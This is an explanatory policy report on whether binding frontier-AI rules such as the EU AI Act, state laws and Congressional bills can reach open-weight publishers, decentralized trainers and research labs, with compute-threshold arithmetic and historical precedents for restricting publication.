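# Can binding frontier AI rules reach open-weight publishers and decentralized trainers?

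## What would a binding regime cover, and who might fall outside it?

A binding regime for frontier AI is a set of rules for the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, backed by penalties or the power to stop a training run or a release. Voluntary commitments have neither, and a company can drop them when they get expensive. Proposals for binding rules are usually designed around a few large companies that train a model in a data center, keep it on their own servers and sell access to it. Such companies are fairly easy to regulate because they have an address, staff and revenue, and can switch the model off if a court orders it. But some developers publish their models for anyone to download. Some of those developers are in countries where the regulator has no authority, a few are universities or nonprofits, and since 2024 small startups have trained models on computers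 spread across several continents.

The argument for coercion starts from a collective-action problem: each developer gains by moving fast, while everybody shares the risk. Suppose there are ten developers. Skipping a few months of safety testing is worth 3 units to whoever skips it, and adds 10 units of expected harm, which land equally on all ten. A developer that hurries collects 3 and bears 1 of the harm it causes, so it hurries. If all ten reason this way, each collects 3 and bears 10, and every one of them would have been better off had they all tested. No developer can fix this alone, because testing alone costs it 3 and spares it only 1. So restraint has to bind everyone, and someone has to enforce it. (The numbers are invented. In reality much of the harm would land on people who develop nothing, which makes the private incentive worse.)

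The objection is that binding rules can't reach everyone. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel observe in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. How much this weakens the case for binding rules depends on how the harms add up. In the example, with nine developers bound and one outside, each bound developer ends up 1 unit worse off instead of 7, so the rules are still well worth having. They help much less if the danger is a weakest-link risk, one whose overall level depends mainly on the least careful participant. If a single public model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the care taken by the other nine developers would do very little to reduce the risk. The rules might also push talent, money and users toward whoever stays outside, an effect usually called leakage. Either way, much depends on who the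 outsiders are and what power a government has over them.

### Weights, and what it means to publish them

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them gradually, and they determine how the model responds to any input. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The file is about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight and still 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte per weight, so hardly anyone can run the model at home, although anyone can download it.

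An open-weight release puts that file where the public can get it. The explainer *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* places such releases between closed and fully open models. The weights of a closed model, such as GPT-5 or Claude, stay on the provider's servers, and customers send their requests there. With a fully open model, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2, the developer publishes the training data and training code as well as the weights. Most of the models that people loosely call "open source" are open-weight models, released without their training data and code.

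The weights matter most to a regulator because whoever has them can run and change the model. Özcan and colleagues stress that a publisher cannot recall weights it has released. Users can also strip out a model's safeguards at little cost by fine-tuning it, which means retraining it a little on new data. Even well-meaning users can weaken the safeguards this way by accident. Publishers' licenses forbid certain uses but are hard to enforce. Meta's license prohibited military use, for example, but its models allegedly ended up in Chinese military work.

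Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that running a large open-weight model for many users takes specialized chips, which mostly sit in large clusters and cost more than most people can pay. Someone who has the weights may therefore still be unable to use them at scale. This means a government can still act on the chips after a model is released, at least for models the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, though it has much less to act on when a model fits on one good computer.

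### Who publishes weights at the end of 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026. At first it offered the model only through its own apps and paid API, and its product site, Kimi, promised the full weights by November 4. The weights then appeared on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models, where the download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists a license specific to that model. To limit the model's hacking ability, Moonshot cut hacking material from its training data before releasing the weights, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

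The French company Mistral also released a service first and the weights later. It opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4, a model with a trillion weights, on October 6. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, described a plan for developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities to test the model for about three weeks before Mistral released the weights under a custom license. The weights came out at the end of the month. Mistral had kept training the model in the meantime, and the published version was stronger than the first preview. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, had risen from 28% to 41%. A regulator relying on tests of a preview would want to know about changes of that size.

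Amazon left no such interval when it introduced its Ergo model on December 1. It released the weights in the same announcement, calling Ergo "a fully open-weights model." Amazon (2026) says it released the weights because customers wanted control. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and is the first open-weight model that Amazon developed in-house, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Amazon kept back a "Turbo" mode, now in limited preview, that runs on its own chips and produces text about five times as fast as its standard service, as Millward reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (2026).

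Alibaba, the Chinese technology group behind the Qwen models, is harder to classify. In August 2026 it published the weights of its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, a first for the Max line, according to a Korean-language forum post, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Three months later it released the successor, Qwen4-Max, only through its apps and paid interface, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). In early December it published weights from the new generation, but for a much smaller model meant for local use, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

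Developers can switch between open and closed releases, and some do both at once. Meta, which did more than anyone to popularize open weights, released its first closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. By December, Amazon was comparing Ergo with open-weight rivals that included a "Muse Spark Open", so Meta seems to have returned at least partly to open weights. Amazon's list also includes GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. OpenAI and Google keep their flagship models closed but publish weights for their gpt-oss and Gemma models. A binding rule would have to apply to each model and each release, because one that sorted companies into open and closed would be out of date within months.

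### Computing power, in one place or many

Regulators also look for something they can measure before a model exists, and the favorite is the amount of computing that goes into training it. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication. Mistral Large 4 gives an idea of the scale. By Franzen's account Mistral trained it for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips. If each chip sustained 10^15 operations per second (a plausible round number, not one that Mistral has published), then over some 5 million seconds the total comes to

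4,000 × 10^15 × 5,000,000 = 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Legal thresholds are based on the total number of operations, while chip makers quote speeds in operations per second, often written as "FLOPS". Confusing the two is a common mistake that makes any comparison meaningless.

Total FLOP is a rough proxy for what a model can do, so several laws and bills use it to decide whom they cover. It is also a practical measure because large training runs have traditionally happened in a single data center full of tightly connected chips. Kryś and colleagues note that such sites are easy to detect and have few owners. They put the power demand of the largest runs in 2025 at well above 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use.

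That demand is one reason training has begun to spread out. Building enough power supply in one place is difficult, so some companies split a training run between sites. Kryś and colleagues call this distributed training, in which one organization coordinates several distant pools of computers. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is an example. Splitting the run changes little about who is responsible, since OpenAI still decides what to train and when to stop, but inspections would have to cover more sites.

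In decentralized training, many independent parties contribute the computers, and there is little or no central control. The standard example is INTELLECT-1, a model with about 10 billion weights. The startup Prime Intellect organized its training on machines on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. New methods made this possible by letting computers exchange data only rarely. INTELLECT-1 fits the definition a little loosely, since a company organized the training. Kryś and colleagues found that no training system had become fully decentralized by mid-2025, although that was a stated goal. In a fully decentralized system, no main server would combine everyone's work and no organization would assign the tasks. Newcomers could join without approval, and the other machines would carry on if one dropped out.

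### Four kinds of outsider

A developer can fall outside a regime because lawmakers exempt it, or because the law covers it but nobody can make it comply. To enforce the law in the second case, a regulator could fine or give orders to a legal person, meaning a company or other body. It could also try to control the model's release, the hardware, or later use of the model by others.

**A domestic company that publishes weights.** For the United States this is Amazon, and for the European Union it is Mistral. Before release, the regulator has nearly as much power over such a company as over a closed developer, because the company has assets, known data centers and a publication date. It would fall outside the regime only if the law exempted open weights or courts treated publishing them as protected speech. The regulator loses most of its power at release, because Amazon cannot withdraw Ergo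 if it turns out to be dangerous, whereas a closed developer can withdraw its model. Between the public announcement and the release of the weights, a government would have had about twelve days to step in with Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three weeks with Mistral Large 4, and no time with Ergo. Requiring advance notice would give governments more time.

For the United States, **foreign publishers** include Moonshot, Alibaba and Mistral. A regulator can't reach the company itself unless it has something to lose in the regulator's country. Alibaba sells cloud services abroad and could lose those customers, but a developer that only uploads a file may have nothing to lose. The regulator has somewhat more control over the release, because foreign publishers also use Hugging Face, an American company that an American court could order to take a file down, though other sites could still host copies. Kryś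 and colleagues expect export controls on chips to stay relevant, since spreading out a training run does not reduce the computing it needs. However, *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* reports that Zhipu trained GLM-5, a model with 744 billion weights, entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. After the weights are released, the regulator can still address domestic use by putting duties on the cloud companies and businesses that run the model.

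Regulators could easily identify the legal person responsible for a university or nonprofit lab such as Ai2, the nonprofit behind OLMo, which has an address and a board. Penalties are harder to set. A fine based on a share of sales would mean little to a lab that sells almost nothing, while a fixed fine large enough to worry Amazon could close one. Ai2 also publishes its data and training code along with the weights, so a rule that covered only weights would leave the rest in circulation. Hardware may give regulators the most leverage, because academic groups often train on machines owned by a government, a donor or a cloud company, and the owner can attach conditions. Such labs seem less likely to evade the rules than to be left out by lawmakers, who may exempt research or set the compute threshold well above what a university can afford.

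**A network of contributors with no clear owner.** All four handles are weak here. There may be no legal person, or there may be thousands in dozens of countries, each of whom contributed a small part. There may also be no distinct act of release. In the most common way of splitting up a training run, each group of machines works on its own full copy of the model, so many contributors already have the weights before anyone announces anything. The hardware could include consumer graphics cards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this a "no off-switch problem" because a regulator has no single point of control.

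For now, this fourth outsider is partly hypothetical. The best-known projects have startups behind them, and Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that these had raised around $145 million in venture capital, including $50 million by Nous Research and $20 million by Prime Intellect. These companies are legal persons, so a regulator can order them to stop a training run while they still coordinate it. If the startups succeed in making themselves unnecessary, regulators would have to target later use of the model instead. Customers must be able to find anyone who sells access to the finished model, so regulators can too, but developers are also working on ways to run models across the same kind of network.

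## Do existing laws and bills cover open-weight releases?

Existing laws mostly cover open-weight releases. The European Union's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to very large models whether or not the developer publishes the weights. Publishers fall outside these laws mainly because they use too little computing power or earn too little revenue. The cutoffs differ a lot, so a model can be covered in Europe but not in America. Mistral Large 4 is probably subject to the Act's heaviest duties and to none under the American laws, because its training seems to have taken more than the Act's cutoff of 10^25 FLOP but less than the American cutoff of 10^26.

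### The European Union

The AI Act regulates the provider of a general-purpose model, which is usually the company that developed it and put it on the EU market. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, uploading weights to a public repository counts as putting a model on the market, and the provider is the developer, even if someone else owns the repository. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

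Article 53(2) waives the first two duties for open-source models. To qualify, a provider has to publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a license that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The Commission reads these conditions narrowly, so a model does not qualify if people have to pay for it, or if its license forbids commercial use or makes companies with many users ask for separate permission. The custom licenses on Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4 would need checking clause by clause.

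The license makes no difference for the largest models, because the waiver excludes models with "systemic risk". Article 51 defines these as models with "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that any model trained on more than 10^25 FLOP has them. A provider can try to rebut that presumption, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold based on evidence such as test results or the number of businesses using it. Mistral Large 4 is at twice the threshold by the rough estimate above, so publishing its weights would not have relieved Mistral of any obligations.

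Article 55 gives providers in this class four more duties. They must test the model, including by attacking it; assess and reduce the systemic risks it poses; report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office; and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. These duties suit a model on a company's own servers better than an open-weight one, for which nearly everything useful in Article 55 has to happen before release. After publication, guarding the weights against theft no longer makes sense, and the publisher can't see what happens on other people's machines, so it may learn of an incident from news reports.

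The Commission should get some warning before a release. A provider has to notify it within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or of learning that it will, and under the guidelines, providers should estimate the total before the main training run begins. If the estimate for Mistral Large 4 is right, Mistral had to notify the Commission well before the October preview. But a provider can publish without waiting for an answer, so the Commission has to act on its own initiative if it wants to stop a release.

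These rules mostly don't cover people who download a model and modify it. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For Mistral Large 4, that would be about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, or nearly three weeks on all 4,000 of Mistral's chips. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who makes a published model dangerous will usually have no obligations under this part of the Act, and the original publisher will be the only party with safety duties. A much lower cutoff would turn thousands of hobbyists into regulated providers.

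The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even a publisher with almost no sales could be fined up to €15 million. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral Large 4 and Ergo are too new to qualify for that grace period.

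### California, New York and Illinois

American states began with a much stricter proposal, California's SB 1047. Before training a model, developers would have had to build in a way to shut it down completely. Open-weight developers objected that they could not shut down copies on other people's computers. The legislature narrowed the duty to copies under the developer's control, which made it possible to obey but left published copies uncovered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. After the controversy, several state legislatures shifted their attention from liability to transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

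California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning. Developers of such models count as "large" if they and their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state.

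Deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so publishing weights triggers the report just as selling access does. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only against large developers. A startup with $20 million in revenue that published a frontier model's weights without a report would break the law but face no fine under it, so SB 53 hardly binds publishers of that size.

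Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute notes in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three share the 10^26 FLOP threshold and use revenue only to identify large developers. The Future of Privacy Forum sets out their differences in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California gives developers 15 days to report most safety incidents, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. The two newer laws also raise the maximum fine for repeat violations to $3 million and require large developers to register with a state agency. Illinois also requires outside audits. None of these differences depends on whether a developer publishes its weights.

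These laws give states little control over the developers they cover. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that a company can satisfy the California law with a framework that meets every requirement but commits it to very little, and gives xAI's as an example. In Illinois the company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the law gives no agency explicit power to set standards for the audit. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient with their clients. All three laws leave the decision to publish with the developer. If Amazon trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and its own framework allowed publication, the states could require Amazon to explain the decision but could not overrule it.

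### Proposals in Congress

The federal proposals were similar to the state laws at first but diverged from them within six months. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, CSIS, a Washington research institute, saw signs of a consensus that developers should publish and follow safety frameworks. The bills from the end of 2026 go well beyond that.

| Proposal | Whom it would cover | Government power over a release |
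|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft (June) | Developers with a model over 10^26 FLOP and revenue over $50 million | No advance approval; fines and injunctions for violations |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Any developer with a model over 10^26 FLOP; more duties for big spenders | Temporary orders against an imminent catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (November) | Developers of advanced models | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
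| MONITOR Act (December) | Developers of advanced models | Has to approve a model before release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft (December) | Developers of frontier models | Tests models before use, sets standards and can block a release |

Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the Great American AI Act draft. Unlike the state laws, it required a company to have more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer at all, as the Future of Privacy Forum observes. The draft would also have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. A publisher with little revenue could therefore have trained a model of any size without federal duties, and probably without state duties as well.

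Obernolte and Trahan dropped that revenue floor when they introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. The bill defines a frontier developer as any entity that trains a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. Frontier developers would have to publish a transparency report before or at deployment and report safety incidents. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could also issue emergency orders suspending development or deployment for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and for 90 days at a time on a full finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. An order wouldn't do much good for an open-weight model unless it arrived before publication.

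The July bill lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in deployment big enough to require a new assessment of catastrophic risk and therefore a new transparency report. This suits staged releases like those of Moonshot and Mistral, because a report on the first stage would not have covered the risks of publishing the weights. A developer that completed both stages on one day, as Amazon did, would need only one report and could publish it that day.

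The U.S. House of Representatives text also affects publishers by letting officials raise the FLOP and revenue thresholds but never lower them. If better methods allow developers to reach today's frontier abilities with a tenth of the computing, the law would not cover those models, and only Congress could change that.

The heavier duties also depend on both revenue and spending. A "large" developer must have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, so a lab that spent $2 billion of a donor's money and gave its models away would stay in the lowest tier. This is odd, because a model can't be withdrawn once its weights are released.

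The rules are less clear for people who modify a model. The FLOP count includes the original training run plus any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Under a literal reading, someone who downloads a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and briefly fine-tunes it has trained a frontier model. The sponsors almost certainly didn't want transparency reports from every hobbyist, and a court would probably try to avoid that reading. The European one-third rule avoids this question.

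By December, proposals in Congress had shifted toward stopping releases. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act, which Trahan now sponsors without Obernolte, with Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The overview mentions no exemption for open weights in any of them, but it is short and could have left one out.

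Critics of the SAFE draft say that developers would need the government's permission to publish. Going by Hashim and colleagues' description, that is only roughly true of SAFE but literally true of the MONITOR Act, under which a developer could not release an advanced model until the government had approved it. Under SAFE, government evaluators inside the company would test the model, the model would have to meet federal standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. So if the government did nothing, a developer whose model had met the standards could apparently release it under SAFE but not under MONITOR. The difference might seem small to a publisher waiting for its test results, but it may matter to American courts, which are usually much more suspicious of rules that require permission in advance.

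SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This could hit open-weight publishers hardest, because they might have to pay for what an altered copy did on a machine they didn't know about, while a closed developer can monitor and patch its model. The effect would depend largely on whether the final text holds publishers responsible for other people's versions. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately.

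A June 2026 White House executive order set up a voluntary framework for the government to examine the hacking abilities of new models before release, but the framework reportedly excludes open-weight models. Officials have not published it. People familiar with it said it covers only closed, "state-of-the-art" models that pose a national security risk, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. Tech Brew suggests open models were likely left out because users can remove their safeguards, which would make a review of them of little use, and because the administration wants American companies to publish more models to compete with China's.

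The second reason is a policy choice. The first is weaker than it looks. Removing safeguards makes it less useful to test how well a model refuses harmful requests, but more useful to test what the model can do without them, because the public will get those capabilities, so a government that cared only about hacking ability would want to see open-weight models first.

### Sorting by model, company or capability

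Lawmakers can decide whom to cover by the size of the model, the size of the company, or what the model can do. Most of the rules above combine these tests, and a hypothetical case shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a startup with $5 million in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights under a fully open license. On the assumptions used earlier for Mistral, training would take 4,000 chips about three months, or about 8.3 million chip-hours. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $25 million.

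The startup's model is at three times the European compute threshold, so the startup loses the open-source waiver and has the same Article 55 duties as OpenAI. In the United States, the model is at less than a third of the 10^26 FLOP threshold, so the three state laws, the Great American AI Act draft and the July FRONTIER Act would not cover it. A developer can work out in advance whether a FLOP threshold applies, though a regulator may not be able to check the figure. Either Europe is burdening a company that poses little danger or American lawmakers are failing to cover a dangerous one, and the FLOP count alone can't settle which.

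**By company.** Under a company test, the startup is exempt nearly everywhere. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for this kind of rule in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They argue that training compute is a poor and increasingly outdated proxy for risk, partly because developers now get better results by using more compute after the main training run. They also argue that much of the danger comes from how a company behaves as a whole, including how it protects its secrets and what it does with unreleased models, which a rule tied to one finished model handles badly. They would therefore cover the companies that spend the most on AI research and development, with a threshold of perhaps $1 billion a year. Small developers would know they were exempt and would not have to count FLOP.

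The July FRONTIER Act adopts part of this idea in its spending tiers, which some supporters liked. In a statement included in *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised the act for focusing on a handful of companies and leaving everyone else alone.

The argument is strong for closed developers, whose riskiest activities may never involve a release. It is weaker for publishers because it assumes that a company spending $25 million won't produce one of the most dangerous models. That may be true if the company starts from nothing, but it could instead download a model that cost someone else a hundred times as much and spend its $25 million on making it better at biology or hacking. Its own spending would then be a poor measure of how dangerous the released model is. A company test also treats a small publisher's mistake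 as small, although the publisher's weights spread just as widely as Amazon's.

A capability test would cover the startup if its model could, for example, guide an amateur through making a pathogen, regardless of what the startup had spent. Capability is presumably what the public cares about. The European Commission can already do something similar by designating a model below 10^25 FLOP. The July FRONTIER Act would not allow this. Its emergency orders depend on a finding of danger, but the Secretary of Commerce could issue them only to developers that have passed 10^26 FLOP, so the startup could not receive one even if the Secretary had proof that its model was dangerous.

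Under a pure capability test, nobody knows whether the law applies to a model until someone has tested it. If the startup runs the tests itself, it decides whether it is regulated, and lax testing could miss the capabilities that would trigger the law. Having the government test every new model would avoid this, but thousands appear on Hugging Face every week. A workable law would probably use training FLOP to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which further duties apply. If the testing threshold were 10^25 FLOP, the startup would have to submit its model for testing before publishing the weights. If the tests found nothing alarming, it could publish them without taking on the rest of OpenAI's duties.

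## Could the rules bind universities and nonprofit labs, or limit what researchers publish?

Binding rules could legally cover universities and nonprofits, but at today's thresholds the heavier duties would apply to almost none of them, because their models use too little computing power. Stopping researchers from publishing a method is harder. The United States has tried to control publication in nuclear physics, cryptography and virology, but it made secrecy the legal default only for nuclear technology.

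### How close these labs are to the thresholds

In September 2025, the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, one of the largest models from public institutions. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how they trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer that also serves other sciences. *Apertus* (2025) reports that training the larger version, which has 70 billion weights, took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about two-thirds of the European cutoff for systemic risk (10^25) and a fifteenth of the American cutoff (10^26).

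Ai2's Olmo 3 is smaller. A common rule of thumb, which *ÜberWeb* (2026) also uses, is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token, a token being a word or part of a word. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the version with 32 billion weights went through about 5.5 trillion tokens in its main training stage, so the total is roughly

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (5.5 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP,

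or a ninth of the European cutoff and about 1% of the American one.

A public lab could cross the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP with existing machines. The Swiss team estimates that it could repeat the Apertus run in about 90 days on 4,096 chips. At that rate, it would take four and a half months to reach 10^25 FLOP but nearly four years to reach the American threshold of 10^26, so a university would need a much larger machine to come under the American laws.

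Both models are well above a lower European threshold of 10^23 FLOP of training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats language models above it as general-purpose, and so subject to the basic duties. The open-source waiver reduces these duties to a copyright policy and a training-data summary, and it exempts foreign developers such as Ai2 from appointing a representative in the EU. The two remaining duties seem manageable for a public lab, since the Swiss team planned from the start to comply with the AI Act.

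### Europe's research exemption

Even the light duties might not apply to a model that counts as scientific research. Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts models developed and "put into service" purely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. EU lawmakers left both paragraphs unchanged when they amended the Act in July 2026.

An open lab may fall outside the research exemption in paragraph 6 because of the phrase "put into service". Under EU law, putting a model into service means using it oneself or supplying it directly to a user, while placing it on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Paragraph 6 mentions only putting into service. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, therefore read it as covering work inside a lab and direct handovers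 to collaborators. On their reading, a lab may lose the exemption when it uploads the model to a public repository, even though major AI conferences encourage authors to do so. Releasing the model for free doesn't avoid this, because the Act's definition of making a model available includes free supply. Their reading is also consistent with Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which says that a system that comes out of research must still comply once someone places it on the market.

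The best argument for exempting universities is that the Act covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity", and a university posting a model alongside a paper isn't doing business. Under EU guidance on product rules, occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists don't count as commercial, and other cases depend on how regularly someone supplies a product and why. A doctoral student who uploads one model would probably be exempt under that test. Ai2 looks more like a provider because it publishes successive generations of models for anyone to build on, and nonprofits can count as commercial under the same guidance. Wernick and Meding think "commercial activity" is broad enough to include professional work generally. However, the Act's preamble, which isn't binding, suggests that people who develop general-purpose models for scientific research have no provider duties. Only the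 EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

Wernick and Meding suggest that researchers release weights without a user interface, state that the model is only for research, and make downloaders agree to that. They concede that this doesn't work well for general-purpose models. They don't mention that a research-only license would also forfeit the open-source waiver, which requires that anyone be free to use and change the model. A lab that restricted its license and then failed to qualify for the research exemption would have more duties than if it had published openly.

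Below 10^25 FLOP, then, the exemption makes little difference to a lab with an open license. It would matter much more if a successor to Apertus crossed that threshold and a university had to meet the full systemic-risk duties. Wernick and Meding want the EU to confirm that researchers may publish, perhaps with a label such as "pre-compliant research publications", while preventing companies from using that route for commercial products. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, a version of the argument for the machine-learning conference ICML, also calls for changes to the Act. A blanket freedom to publish would be hard to defend for the largest models, since published weights carry the same risks whoever trained them.

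### Revenue tests

In America, revenue tests have much of the effect of a research exemption. A nonprofit with little income that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP on donated computers would, like a small startup, avoid California's fines and the heavier duties in the July FRONTIER Act.

How lawmakers define revenue could change this. Nonprofits usually count donations as revenue, so a single large gift could push a lab over the threshold. A big research university takes in billions of dollars from tuition, grants and hospitals, so a literal revenue test might cover it but miss an independent institute that trained an identical model. A test based on the market value of the computing used to build the model would treat the two alike. It would also cover a lab that pays nothing for computing because a donor lends it the machines.

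### Publishing a method instead of a model

A lab can also spread capability without releasing weights, by publishing a way to train models with less computing. The Swiss team did this on a small scale with distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the predictions of a larger one. The stages listed in *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026), including the larger model's predictions, add up to about 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP for three small models. That is less than 12% of the computing the team had used for the 8-billion-weight model that the small ones imitate. The small models were competitive with others of similar size that had taken up to ten times as much computing. Nobody would call these models dangerous, but anyone can read the paper and try the method on a stronger model.

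*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continues, in about two and a half years a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take only as much computing as Apertus did, because 3^2.5 is a little over 15. A university could then train it without coming near a fixed American threshold. This assumes the improvements become public, but companies keep some methods secret, so universities may have to wait longer. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

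A regime that regulates only finished models would not cover any of this. Lawmakers could lower the thresholds as training gets cheaper, but the rules would then cover more and more small developers. The alternative is to slow the spread of the methods themselves, and there are several precedents for trying.

### How governments have limited publication before

The strictest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It made information about building atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using that material for power secret by default, unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that publication was harmless. Such information was called "born secret" because even a private physicist's independent work could be secret from the moment it existed. Disclosure could bring fines or prison. Congress loosened the system in 1954 so that private companies could build a civilian nuclear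 industry, and the National Nuclear Security Administration now decides which information the restrictions cover. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the doctrine violates free speech, partly because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive* magazine.

Other conditions reinforced nuclear secrecy. The government ran the main laboratories, and someone who learned how a bomb worked still needed uranium or plutonium. AI researchers already know most of the relevant methods and work mainly for private companies and universities. Chips are a physical bottleneck too, but a more efficient training method is dangerous because it reduces the number needed.

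Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a government agency that sees a security risk in a patent application can have it kept secret and forbid the inventor to publish or even use the invention. Scher and colleagues note that the government has issued hundreds of these secrecy orders for cryptography. The law would cover very little AI research, because a researcher who wants to spread a training method can post a paper and never apply for a patent.

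**Cryptography.** In the late 1970s academics began publishing strong codes, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes, worried that other governments would adopt them. Secrecy orders on two inventions in 1978 caused an outcry, and the government withdrew them. The American Council on Education then convened a study group, which in 1981 recommended that authors send their papers to the NSA before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Many took part, since it was little trouble. But the system worked only if everyone with a copy of a paper cooperated. In 1989 Xerox held back a paper by its cryptographer Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected, and the programmer John Gilmore posted it on an internet newsgroup.

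In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets through the air. The US government had helped fund both teams, and that December its biosecurity advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would let others repeat the work. The board couldn't compel the journals to comply, and officials couldn't find a workable way to give the details only to scientists who needed them. After a World Health Organization meeting favored full publication, the board reviewed revised papers and voted for publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in 2012. The Dutch government did have some legal power over publication. It made Fouchier apply for an export license before publishing, and then granted it.

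By the time the board looked at the flu papers, the experiments were over and many people knew the results. Later American policy has focused on the stage before an experiment starts. The Biden administration's 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but the White House ordered a replacement the day before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The new rules came out on July 28, 2026, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

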